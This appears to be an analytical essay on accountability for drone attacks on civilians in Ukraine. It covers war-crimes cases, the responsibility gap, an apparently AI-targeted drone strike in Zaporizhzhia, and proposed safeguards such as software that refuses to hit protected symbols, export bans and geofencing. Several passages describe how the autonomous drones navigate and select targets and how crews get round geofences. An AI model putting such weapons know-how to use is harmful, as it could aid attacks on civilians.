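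The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. He argued that people blame the operator of an ordinary machine for the harm it does, or the manufacturer if it was defective, because they could predict how it would behave and had some control over it. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour comes to depend on its experience. The manufacturer did not write the rules it follows, and the operator cannot predict them. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them for something they could neither foresee nor control. Society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for some of the harm they did.

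Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft has chosen to kill them for reasons of its own, not because of a malfunction. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame.

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrongly, and they could not predict what an autonomous system would decide.
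- The commander sent the aircraft out, but the more autonomous it is, the less his orders determine whom it attacks. An army could make commanders accept the risk, as they do with shells that go astray, but Sparrow thought this would be unfair once the weapon was choosing its own targets.
- The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

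Like the soldiers in Sparrow's example, Yurii was signalling to a camera that he was no threat. But unlike in that example, a person in Kherson could see what the drone was approaching, could predict what would happen if it arrived, and could have steered it away. Nothing published suggests that tracking software followed Yurii around the van. Blame is harder to assign for the AI-guided strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia a few weeks earlier.

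There is still no gap in responsibility even if several people took part. A crew can include a pilot, a navigator, someone who arms the drone and an officer watching the video. The Rome Statute covers those who commit a crime jointly, order it or assist it. An order would not excuse the pilot either, because Article 33 rules out that defence when the order is manifestly unlawful, as an order to kill a man selling vegetables would be.

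Because a human operated the drone, somebody deserved the blame for the attack. But whether anybody will have to answer for it depends on investigators finding the unit, naming the operator and proving intent, and then on a state arresting him.

### From a video to a name

Investigators often begin with the channel that posted the footage. The independent Russian outlets ASTRA and Vazhnyye Istorii link the channel "From Mariupol to the Carpathians" to Eskadron, a drone unit in the 18th Combined Arms Army. The news site Most, which covers Kherson, reports that Eskadron grew from a small group of operators into a battalion and is known for readily publishing its attacks on civilians. Militarnyi reports in *Journalists Identify Commanders Responsible for Drone Terror Against Civilians* that journalists at Television Toronto, a Ukrainian media project, used several such channels to identify commanders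 in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. Their clues included the emblems of one unit.

A channel's post does not prove which unit carried out an attack. In May 2026 the same channel published videos of drones hitting marked UN vehicles in Kherson and credited the drone unit of the 18th Army. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Show Footage of Their Strike on UN in Kherson*, the UN responded that it did not know who had carried out the attack. A channel might credit the wrong unit by mistake, or because that unit wants the credit. The defence of the attack on Yurii is even weaker evidence, since a channel can defend another unit's strike.

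The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that the channel also deleted the videos of the UN vehicles. The UN had told both armies about the convoy in advance. Investigators who want to use such a clip in court need to save the original file promptly, record when and where they found it, and be able to show that nobody has altered it since.

Identifying a drone's operator usually requires evidence other than video, because the camera doesn't show the person flying it. A call sign is also of little use until someone matches it to a real name. In June 2026 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), whose counterintelligence branch had collected the evidence, published the names and call signs of ten men from the 404th Motorised Rifle Regiment, another unit of the "Dnepr" Group. The SSU did not explain in its announcement how it had connected each man to each flight. That may be necessary to protect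 its methods, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the identifications.

The Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) describes an example of such evidence from the case of an operator called Suminin. Prosecutors presented a photograph of the drone, which he had sent to acquaintances, and Telegram messages in which he confessed to the attack to his brother and his commander. The messages connected him to the attack and showed what he thought he had done. According to IWPR, the evidence allowed prosecutors to prove in court that the attack was a deliberate war crime.

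Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Slidstvo.Info identified Suminin as a drone operator from Krasnodar who was active in the Kherson sector. In early 2025 one of them phoned him, posing as a member of a Russian youth organisation.

### The ten servicemen of the 404th Regiment

Romanenko (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Ten Russians identified over drone "safari" attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast*, that Ukrainian prosecutors had served notices of suspicion on the ten men in absentia. Under Ukrainian law, a notice of suspicion formally makes someone a suspect and comes before an indictment. Prosecutor General Ruslan Kravchenko said that the operators had watched their victims in real time and that there had been "No military targets", according to UNN's *Prosecutor General*.

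On 9 September the Kherson regional prosecutor's office sent an indictment of all ten men to court, according to UNN's *В суд направили дело против 10 военнослужащих рф за атаки с дронов* (2026). The case against Suminin had already gone further than a notice. Slugger O'Toole's contributor was therefore wrong to write in August that the process could go no further than naming the men.

Prosecutors say the men flew drones from the occupied left bank throughout 2025, guiding some by fibre-optic cable, according to the Ukrainian agency's full text, reprinted by the news aggregator Pressorg24. They accuse the men of attacking a man and a woman on one of Kherson's central streets, a man walking his dogs, and civilian cars. One of the men allegedly attacked rescue workers twice as they responded to earlier shelling. Another munition fell near marked ambulances and a city hospital. The victims suffered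 burns, fractures, pressure injuries and shrapnel wounds, some of them life-threatening.

Intent is easier to prove in some of these attacks than in others. A person walking dogs looks like a civilian to almost anyone, and ambulances are marked so that people can recognize them. Proving intent in the attacks on civilian cars will take more evidence, because soldiers near the river also use ordinary cars. Prosecutors have to show what each operator saw on each flight. A general finding that crews usually had a clear picture would not be enough to convict a particular operator.

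In its headline, the SSU accused the ten of killing civilians, but prosecutors charged them under part 1 of Article 438 of the criminal code, which covers violations of the laws and customs of war and carries 8 to 12 years in prison. Part 2 covers violations combined with intentional killing and allows a life sentence. The prosecutors' summary of the indictment mentions injuries but no deaths. The prosecutors also did not charge the men with crimes against humanity, which Ukraine added to its code in 2024. That was probably sensible, since they can prove a war crime without proving that the men's superiors had a policy.

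The indictment covers attacks in 2025, so it cannot include the attack on Yurii. Two other Ukrainian cases concern drone attacks outside Kherson region. In its announcement of one case, the SSU accuses the commander of a Russian regiment's drone unit of organising attacks on Nikopol. In November 2026 it served a notice of suspicion on the chief of a drone crew from Rubikon, a Russian centre for drone warfare, over three attacks on the city of Sumy, according to InternetUA's *СБУ заочно повідомила підозру начальнику російських дронарів, які атакували FPV-дронами цивільних* (2026).

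| Accused | Alleged conduct | Stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suminin, drone operator | Deliberate attack, Kherson sector | Prosecutors proved the crime in court | IWPR |
| Ten men of the 404th Regiment | Attacks on civilians, medics and rescuers in Kherson region, 2025 | Indictment sent to court, September 2026 | Pressorg24 |
| Commander in the 1199th Regiment | Organising drone attacks on Nikopol and elsewhere | Suspicion in absentia | SSU |
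| Rubikon crew chief | Three attacks on Sumy, August and September 2026, two dead and two injured | Suspicion in absentia, November 2026 | InternetUA |

The Sumy case moved quickly, with a notice within about three months of the attacks. Still, four cases and thirteen accused are very few compared with the thousands of people drones have killed or injured. Andrii Kovanyi, a spokesman for Kherson's police, told the Kyiv Independent that attacks like the one on Yurii had happened daily for two years.

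### Custody

Prosecutors may be unable to arrest a drone operator even after identifying him. Most operators are unusually hard to capture because they work across a river, often several kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian soldier, whereas an infantryman who commits a crime in a village may still be there when Ukrainian forces take it. Russia's constitution also forbids the extradition of its citizens.

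If Ukrainian forces did capture an operator, Ukraine could try him. Prisoners of war have immunity for taking part in the fighting but not for war crimes. Article 119 of the Third Geneva Convention also allows a state to keep a prisoner who faces serious criminal charges until the proceedings are over, even when it sends the others home. But Ukraine might prefer to exchange him for its own soldiers.

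Ukrainian forces have killed some operators instead. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine destroys Russian drone unit after Kherson infant killed* reported that Ukrainian drones had struck the crew that killed a one-year-old boy in the village of Pravdyne on 9 July 2025. Ukraine's General Staff announced the strike three days later. Korabelov.info mentions media reports that at least three servicemen connected with Eskadron, including an administrator of the channel, died in June 2026.

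Operators are combatants, so Ukraine may lawfully attack them whether or not they have committed crimes. But a strike on them is a poor substitute for a trial, because nobody outside the army can check whether it hit the right crew, and a dead operator cannot testify about who gave the orders.

### What commanders may have to answer for

Commanders are easier to identify than pilots, and under Article 28 of the Rome Statute they can be guilty without having ordered a crime. A prosecutor has to show that a commander knew or should have known of the crimes, that he failed to take reasonable measures against them, and that the crimes resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

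Prosecutors may not need the drone pilot's name to convict a commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in several cases that it was enough to identify the perpetrators as members of a unit under the commander's control. A video that proves only which unit flew the drone could therefore help convict an officer.

Suminin's messages could be direct evidence that his commander knew of the crime. If the commander read the confession, he knew from then on and had a duty to act. It is not publicly known what he did. To prove knowledge by more senior officers, such as Mikhail Teplinsky, whom the Commission named as head of the "Dnepr" Group, prosecutors would rely more on the scale of the attacks and the publicity around them.

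Causation and the failure to take reasonable measures would be harder to prove. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, for crimes his militia had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. A Russian general whose headquarters is in the same theatre as his drone crews could make that argument less easily. He might instead claim that he had ordered investigations but his subordinates neglected them.

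A comparison of the two armies gives some reason to look at commanders. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington estimates that Russia made about two million small piloted attack drones in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million, yet it finds that Russian forces strike civilians significantly more often. Orders, training and discipline are a likelier explanation for the difference than flying by video, which pilots in both armies do. Any comparison is uncertain, however, because investigators lack access to occupied territory.

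### The international courts

The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over the Kherson attacks because they took place in Ukraine, even though Russia is not a member. Ukraine accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration during the earlier phase of the war and became a full member in January 2025. On joining, it also declared that for seven years it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The legal effect of that declaration is disputed, but it could make Russia's accusations against Ukrainian drone crews harder for the court to examine.

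The court can issue arrest warrants, openly or under seal, but it has no police of its own, so its member states must carry them out. Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial, so a defendant who stays in Russia can delay the trial indefinitely. Judges may confirm charges against a fugitive, as they did in 2025 against the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony, but they cannot convict him in his absence.

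The court also focuses on the people most responsible and leaves cases to national courts that are willing and able to handle them. It has already issued an arrest warrant for Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, over strikes on the power grid. Its prosecutors are more likely to want a drone operator as a witness against his superiors than as a defendant.

The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine, which Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create in June 2025, will not try drone operators. Only people who were able to control or direct a state's political or military action can be tried for aggression, and a soldier who flies a drone at a market had no such power. His crime is also different, since the tribunal covers the decision to wage the war, not how soldiers fought it. States created the tribunal because the International Criminal Court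 cannot try Russians for aggression while Russia remains outside its statute.

A Slugger O'Toole contributor concludes from this that the responsibility gap has become an "enforcement gap". The phrase is useful, but it describes an old problem, since courts have always struggled to try soldiers whose own government protects them. Drone footage has made it easier to show what happened, but not to arrest suspects.

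### Whether attribution matters without an arrest

Naming an operator who stays in Russia can still have consequences, because he may later travel abroad. Finnish police detained Voislav Torden, a Russian fighter, at Helsinki airport in 2023. Finland's supreme court refused to extradite him to Ukraine, so Finnish prosecutors brought the case. In March 2025 a court in Helsinki sentenced him to life imprisonment for war crimes committed in eastern Ukraine in 2014, nine years before his arrest. The Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so a pilot who is 25 today could risk arrest abroad for decades.

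Under European human rights law, someone convicted in absentia is normally entitled to a new trial if he did not know about the first one and had not given up his right to attend. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that will last for many years. That is a reason to collect statements and original files now, and to hold proceedings in which a defence lawyer can challenge them while witnesses' memories are fresh.

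Sanctions are quicker because a government can impose them without a criminal trial. They would have little effect on a soldier with no money abroad and no plans to travel. They could have more effect on senior officers and, once investigators have identified a drone unit, on the companies and fundraisers that supply it.

A peace agreement could prevent later trials. An early American draft in November 2025 proposed a full amnesty for all parties. An amnesty could keep a named operator out of a Ukrainian court, though foreign courts might refuse to recognise it. The record of what he had done would remain, which has some value for Yurii and other victims, particularly when a Russian channel calls them soldiers. Compensation claims depend mainly on proof that Russian forces caused the injury, which does not require the pilot's name.

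There is much less reason to expect attribution alone to protect anybody, because an operator who can reasonably expect never to face a judge has little to fear from being named. The drone attacked Yurii exactly eight weeks after Ukraine announced the notices against the ten men. The timing is not a fair test of deterrence, however, because the men belonged to a different unit from the one associated with the channel that defended the attack.

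## The AI-guided strike on a Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, four weeks before the attack on Yurii, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city upriver from Nikopol, and killed three people. Nobody appears to have been flying the drone, and The New York Times reported on 24 August that an AI system on board had decided where and when to strike. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On the day of the strike, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured.

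Operators in Kherson watched civilians on a screen and attacked them, but if the Ukrainian account is right, no operator was watching when the drone reached the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The strike helps to show what a human operator adds. It is also relevant to the opposing claim that a machine might obey the laws of war better than a person does.

### What people decided and what the drone decided

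The drone was an AI version of the Molniya, a cheap one-way drone with fixed wings and a plywood airframe. The standard model needs an operator and a radio link and has a declared range of up to 40 km, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). The AI version has a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russian forces had begun using it in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. "A UAV detector no longer saves you", he wrote, as quoted in Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Such detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and the AI version doesn't send any.

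In an interview the day after the strike, reported in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov said the drones plot a route from what the camera sees, without satellite navigation, and then look for a target near their destination. They usually do this with YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it with a category and a confidence score. The drone can then steer towards a box with the right label. The software can look only for categories that somebody chose in advance and trained it to recognise with example pictures.

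According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), somebody programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the final target, perhaps propane tanks. So people chose the place, the kind of object and the time of launch, and left only the choice of the specific object to the software.

The drone never hit its target. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. Nothing published suggests that the software had detected the three victims, let alone selected them. A pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the building and hit the tanks, possibly killing more people, so the lack of a pilot did not necessarily make the outcome worse.

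### The evidence that nobody was flying

The New York Times relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to Meduza's summary of their findings, the drones had no antennas, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained Jetson Orins, small computers made by the American company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. One of the computers was unencrypted and held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack.

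The missing antennas and the radio silence rule out a pilot using radio, but not one using a fibre-optic cable. Euromaidan Press cites Beskrestnov as saying that Russia is already testing a Molniya with such a cable, which would also emit no radio signals. If this drone had used one, investigators should have found the cable or its spool in the wreckage, but the press accounts mention neither. The computer and the terrain images show that the drone could navigate by itself. Only the code shows that it could also select a target, because the code contains a list of things to attack, which navigation does not require.

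The reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode. Their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so outsiders have to infer what it carried from the drones that flew with it. This inference is reasonable, but finding the code in the fatal drone would be stronger evidence. Intact drones are also dangerous to examine. Beskrestnov noted that a Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit that detonates the explosive when someone opens the cover.

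Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. An earlier CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat "despite resulting civilian casualties". Casualties include the injured, so the two statements may be consistent. V2U drones also attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Similar killings may therefore have happened before the Zaporizhzhia strike without being well documented.

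Most of the killing still appears to involve human operators. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians in Ukraine in July 2026, the highest monthly toll of the war, according to Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026).

### A comparison with the attack on Yurii

Danielle Bell, the head of the UN monitoring mission, told a UN briefing in Geneva that the operator of a short-range drone "can see the target in real time". This was true of the August attack on Kherson market, which also involved a one-way drone, but it is no longer true of every Molniya drone.

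| Question | Kherson market, 4 August 2026 | Zaporizhzhia petrol station, 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the kind of target? | The operator, or whoever gave him orders | Whoever chose the station and trained the software |
| Who picked the object to hit? | The operator, while watching | The software, near the station |
| Who saw the victims? | The operator, for nearly 40 seconds | Nobody |
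| Who could have called it off? | The operator, until the last moments | Nobody, once the drone had taken off |
| Who could be charged? | The operator, anyone who ordered the attack, and commanders | Whoever planned or ordered the flight, and commanders |

Without a link to the drone, nobody could fulfil the duty to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but a shell lands quickly. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 15 minutes to cover 25 km, and by then other people will have replaced most of those who were at a petrol station when it was launched. Whoever launched the drone could know that civilians would probably be there, but not which ones or how many.

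A person chose the petrol station, so this strike is a poor example of the responsibility gap that worries some philosophers. Article 8(2)(b)(ii) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to attack civilian objects intentionally, and a prosecutor could charge the planners without proving that anyone saw the victims. The planners might answer that the station supplied fuel to the army, which could make it a lawful target. They would then have to explain why they expected the military gain to justify the danger to the people there. Blame would be much harder to assign if they had sent the drone to a district and let the software attack any vehicle it found.

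The planners of the strike are hard to identify because the drone had no radio link, so it gave off no signal to trace and sent back no video for a Telegram channel to publish. Euromaidan Press reports that preliminary Ukrainian assessments point to Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main user of the AI version, operating alongside Rubikon, the drone centre whose crew chief Ukraine has accused over the Sumy attacks. That narrows the search but does not show who launched this drone.

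A recovered computer could contain a written targeting rule, which the UN Commission did not have in Kherson. Code listing the objects a drone should attack is direct evidence of what somebody wanted it to hit, but it would not show whether they knew that a particular object was civilian.

### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He did not expect them to be perfect, and thought that even an imperfect machine would save civilian lives if it made fewer unlawful attacks than people. He gave six reasons:

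- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at.
- Engineers can give it a wider range of sensors than a soldier has.
- It does not act out of fear, anger or frustration.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore information that contradicts what they expect. Arkin thought this had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes in 1988.
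- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- If it works alongside soldiers, it can record and report their violations.

Arkin cited a US Army survey conducted in Iraq in late summer 2006 as evidence of how soldiers behave. An army mental health team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. The survey was the fourth of its kind in the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

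Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property when it was unnecessary. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants.

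An official presenting the results said that the troops who had such thoughts "did not act on them", according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. That may be true of torture, which she was discussing, but not of the 10 per cent who admitted to mistreatment. She also credited the troops' leaders with keeping them in check, but the survey gives some reason to doubt this, since over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat non-combatants.

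The survey is good evidence that trained soldiers often fall short of the law's standards, at least in their attitudes, but it did not test a machine and so does not show that one would do better. Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. He listed several unsolved problems, including telling combatants from non-combatants, turning the law into rules a machine can apply, and making clear who is responsible for what the machine does.

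Machine vision has improved greatly since then, and software can now easily find a person or a van in a video. Telling whether that person is a soldier remains harder, partly because the video often doesn't contain the necessary information. An off-duty soldier in jeans looks like anyone else on video, whether a person or a program interprets it.

Kherson complicates Arkin's argument because drone crews already had some of the advantages he hoped robots would bring. The operator who attacked Yurii was in no danger from him, so self-preservation cannot explain the attack. The crews also recorded what they did, but the recordings became propaganda. Replacing the operators with machines would still have removed emotion, which could have mattered where operators attacked out of anger or enjoyment.

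But people also have colder reasons for killing civilians. Arkin listed several, including punishment, strategic usefulness and "shooting anything that moves", and wrote that such thinking was alien to artificial intelligence and would probably remain so. Even so, a commander who wants to empty a city can use a drone that has no motives of its own.

Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two scholars writing in Asia Times about the strike, object to Arkin's kind of argument on different grounds. The law requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and they argue that only a human can make this judgement, however accurate the machine. They may be right, but somebody decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a large city, so requiring a human to make the judgement does not ensure that he makes it well.

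### A weapon that refuses

Galliott and Scholz make a more modest proposal that avoids most of the problems Arkin left open. They want weapons to contain software that detects protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender, and averts the attack when it finds one. The software would not have to work out whether an attack is lawful. They call this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, and argue that fear of speculative future AI has distracted people from making present weapons more lawful.

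The limit could work on a drone with a human pilot, so it is directly relevant to Kherson. If an operator there followed a marked ambulance and ordered the drone to release its munition, software on the drone would check the camera's picture for a red cross or red crescent. If it detected one with enough confidence, it would block the release.

Whether this would work depends on the camera. From 80 metres up, a 4K camera with a 70-degree field of view covers a strip about 112 metres wide, or roughly 3 centimetres per pixel. A red cross one metre across would be more than 30 pixels wide, which should be enough to recognise if it is on the roof. A drone that hovers before a drop also gives the software several seconds to detect the cross. A typical one-way drone has a poorer analogue camera, which would show the same cross about 20 pixels wide at ten metres, and a drone flying at 70 km/h covers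 that distance in half a second. The software might still have time to disarm the explosive, but the drone would probably hit the ambulance anyway.

The limit would be less useful at night, because a thermal camera shows differences in heat and may not show a painted cross at all. It would probably not have saved Serhii Kuchirenko, the doctor killed in Antonivka by a drone with a thermal camera. It would also fail if ambulance crews covered their markings for fear that they attracted drones.

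Critics say that an enemy could fool the software or paint red crosses on military lorries. Galliott and Scholz conclude that the case for the limit survives these objections, and there is good reason to agree. If this software wrongly detects a red cross, the attacker loses a chance to hit a lawful target, whereas a mistake by software that selects targets may kill a civilian. Misusing the red cross also already breaches the laws of war and puts an army's own medics at risk.

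The more serious weakness is that the limit would protect few people. Neither Anastasia Pavlenko nor Yurii carried a protected symbol. The 68-year-old man in Antonivka who raised his hands might have been safer if the software had interpreted this as surrender. Petrol stations are not specially protected sites, so the limit would not have stopped the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Dams have special protection under Additional Protocol I, and Beskrestnov told NV that Russian forces were using AI drones against the Dnipro hydroelectric station. But that protection depends on whether an attack could release the water and cause severe civilian losses. The software cannot determine this from camera images, so it would have to treat every dam as off limits.

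### An order to hit anything that moves

The main reply to Arkin is that a machine follows whatever rule people give it. It may follow a lawful rule more reliably than an angry soldier would, but it will also follow a rule that anything moving in a "red zone" is a target, as Russian channels have announced for parts of Kherson.

As a description of the technology, this is well supported. Arkin himself defines autonomy in robotics as leaving decisions to a machine "pre-programmed by a human", and the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones, as Ukrainian experts describe it, fits that definition. Writing the rule would not be difficult. The public version of YOLOv5 already recognises 80 kinds of object, including people, bicycles, cars and buses. Somebody who wanted a drone to attack cyclists would not need to train new software to find them, though getting the drone to hit one would take more work.

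A program that labels objects in a picture cannot refuse an order, but companies train chatbots to turn down certain requests, and a future weapon might run on software that could do something similar. Such systems can refuse only if somebody has built in that ability and nobody has removed it. A human operator can refuse without his commander's permission, even if he will be punished for it. How much protection civilians would lose if software replaced operators depends on how often operators now hold back, which nobody has been able to measure in Kherson.

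The claim that machines would do this on a greater scale is partly conjecture, but the reasoning is sound. One crew could launch many drones without a pilot for each, and the group of six over Zaporizhzhia suggests that Russian forces are moving in that direction. Kherson relies heavily on jamming the link between drone and operator, which does not work against a drone that has no link. Beskrestnov also said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, so Russia would have plenty of aircraft to convert.

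But nobody has documented autonomous drones hunting pedestrians or cars the way operators do in Kherson. A cyclist who swerves and hides under trees is harder to hit than a petrol station, which stays in place and appears on maps. The drone in Zaporizhzhia could not get around a building. Better software may solve this problem soon, but for now the prediction of larger massacres goes beyond what anyone has observed. Such drones can also be shot down, as Ukrainian crews did with an AI Molniya over Zaporizhzhia within days of the strike.

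### Whether an army would keep the limit

A second reply is that a force that wants to attack civilians will not install limits like the one Galliott and Scholz propose, and will remove any that a manufacturer installs. The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Commanders who tolerate strikes on ambulances, as Russian commanders appear to have done in Kherson, have little reason to pay for software that prevents such strikes.

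The prediction would be weaker if undisciplined crews were responsible for the attacks. Commanders who wanted to stop the attacks could then use a software limit that pilots were unable to switch off, and it would work even when no officer was watching. This is hard to imagine in Kherson, because the Commission found that the attacks followed a policy. The same software could save lives in an army that wants to obey the law but has some soldiers like those in the 2006 survey.

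Even armies that accept the law may resist limits they did not choose. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a study by the European think tank cep, discusses one example, the US defence department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Critics of the company's safeguards argued that they hindered military efficiency. Niël Henk Conradie, who co-wrote the study, replies that avoiding mistaken strikes also saves resources and protects a country's credibility. Because the dispute concerned a supplier's restrictions, it is weak evidence about red crosses, which every army has already agreed not to attack.

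Competition adds to the pressure. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine is testing AI in occupied Crimea that selects its own targets. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August. Schwarz and Dorsey warn that cheap components could drive an arms race, and point out that an enemy's violations do not legally release a state from its own obligations. But it is unclear whether armies under attack will give up an advantage to respect a limit their enemy ignores.

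The commercial drones that crews in Kherson convert into weapons provide better evidence on whether soldiers keep such limits, because manufacturers had already built restrictions into some of them.

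## Sales bans, flight limits, jamming and nets

A company can refuse to sell a drone to an army, or install software that stops it flying over a city. Soldiers and residents near the target can jam its radio or hang a net in its way. These measures do not depend on an operator's conscience or a commander's orders, and since 2022 companies, governments and people in Kherson have tried most of them.

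### Sales bans

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of civilian drones. Human Rights Watch identified DJI drones in 27 of the attacks it documented in Kherson by comparing the display in each video with manuals and other material published by the makers. It also identified drones made by Autel, another Chinese company, in two attacks and by Sudoplatov, a Russian group, in one. The method works best for makers that publish a lot about their products, so it may overstate DJI's share.

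DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine on 26 April 2022 and told Human Rights Watch three years later that it was keeping to this policy. Its terms of sale also forbid combat use. Yet between August and December 2024, the Telegram channel "From Mariupol to the Carpathians" posted photographs of 103 DJI drones in their original packaging, which it said donors had given to Russian units in Kherson region.

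DJI sells mainly through other companies, including online marketplaces, and a buyer can take a drone across a border and resell it. Russian channels have posted receipts that seemed to come from authorised DJI dealers in Russia, and some Moscow shops call themselves authorised dealers. DJI replied that these companies were not authorised. Even if that is true, serial numbers could help DJI find out where the shops get their stock.

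From September 2023 China's government required exporters to have a licence for certain high-performance drones and parts and, temporarily, for some consumer models. It also banned the export of any other civilian drone if the exporter knew, or should have known, that it was for military use. A year later it ended the temporary licence requirement for consumer models, extended the list of controlled parts and kept the ban on exports for military use. The boxed drones show that DJI products still reached the front, although some may have left China before the controls began.

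The weak point of a sales ban is that it relies on the exporter knowing who the final buyer is. A trader who sends 50 drones to a shop in a third country may not know who will buy them, and has a commercial reason not to ask.

The case for export controls is still good. They apply to manufacturers and traders, who have money and a licence to lose, whereas a drone operator across the river has little to fear from a foreign court. Russian factories also depend heavily on imported motors, cameras and electronics, so controls on parts can affect Russian-made drones too. Controls can help even if some shipments get through, because higher prices and delays leave crews with fewer drones. Poberezhnyi and colleagues recommend tougher sanctions on companies that supply Russia with drones or components.

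The main reason for doubt is the scale of supply. Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*, also reports that the total passed 10,000 on one day in October. At 8,836 a day, Russian forces would use about 265,000 one-way drones a month. A ban on one company's products would barely affect the suppliers of an army that can obtain so many. The American computers in the AI-guided Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest that even parts under much stricter controls reach Russian forces.

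Sales bans also affect people who have nothing to do with the attacks. DJI's suspension covers Ukraine as well as Russia, and the company removed its flight software for consumer drones from the App Store in both countries. A farmer or a rescue team would find these restrictions harder to get around than a military unit with its own technicians. Tighter controls on parts would hurt Ukraine's drone factories, which also buy from China. If Russian crews ran short of DJI drones, they might fly more one-way drones with poorer cameras, and any operator who wanted to spare civilians would find it harder to recognise them.

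### Flight limits and identification signals

A built-in flight limit, or geofence, is a list of forbidden areas stored in the drone's software. The drone checks its position from satellite navigation against the list and will not take off inside a forbidden area or cross into one. The boundary would be easy to draw in Kherson, because it could follow the middle of the Dnipro and stop drones launched from the left bank before they reached anyone on the right bank.

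Autel told Human Rights Watch that it uses geofencing to stop its drones operating in Russia and Ukraine. Russian crews still used Autel drones in two attacks in Kherson. They may have got around the geofencing by altering the software or flying drones without the latest update.

In 2017, after Islamic State began dropping grenades from drones, DJI used geofencing to block its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked the company to block Russian forces' drones. DJI offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally requested it, but warned that the limit would apply to every DJI drone in the country except those whose owners did not update them. Ukrainian soldiers also relied on DJI drones, so the measure might have hindered them more than the Russians.

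DJI told Human Rights Watch that it does not track its users and that its drones have no function for monitoring or disabling them remotely. Such a function would raise serious privacy concerns, as DJI points out. It would also give the company, and any government able to pressure it, the power to ground drones worldwide. But without one, DJI cannot stop a drone after learning that a crew has armed it.

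Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its serial number and position, and often its pilot's position, to any suitable receiver nearby. Police use these signals to find people who fly drones near airports. The signal would not have protected Anastasia Pavlenko, but a recording of it could have connected the drone that attacked her to a launch site and perhaps to a purchase. In a war, enemy gunners can use the same signal to aim, so both armies have a strong reason to switch it off.

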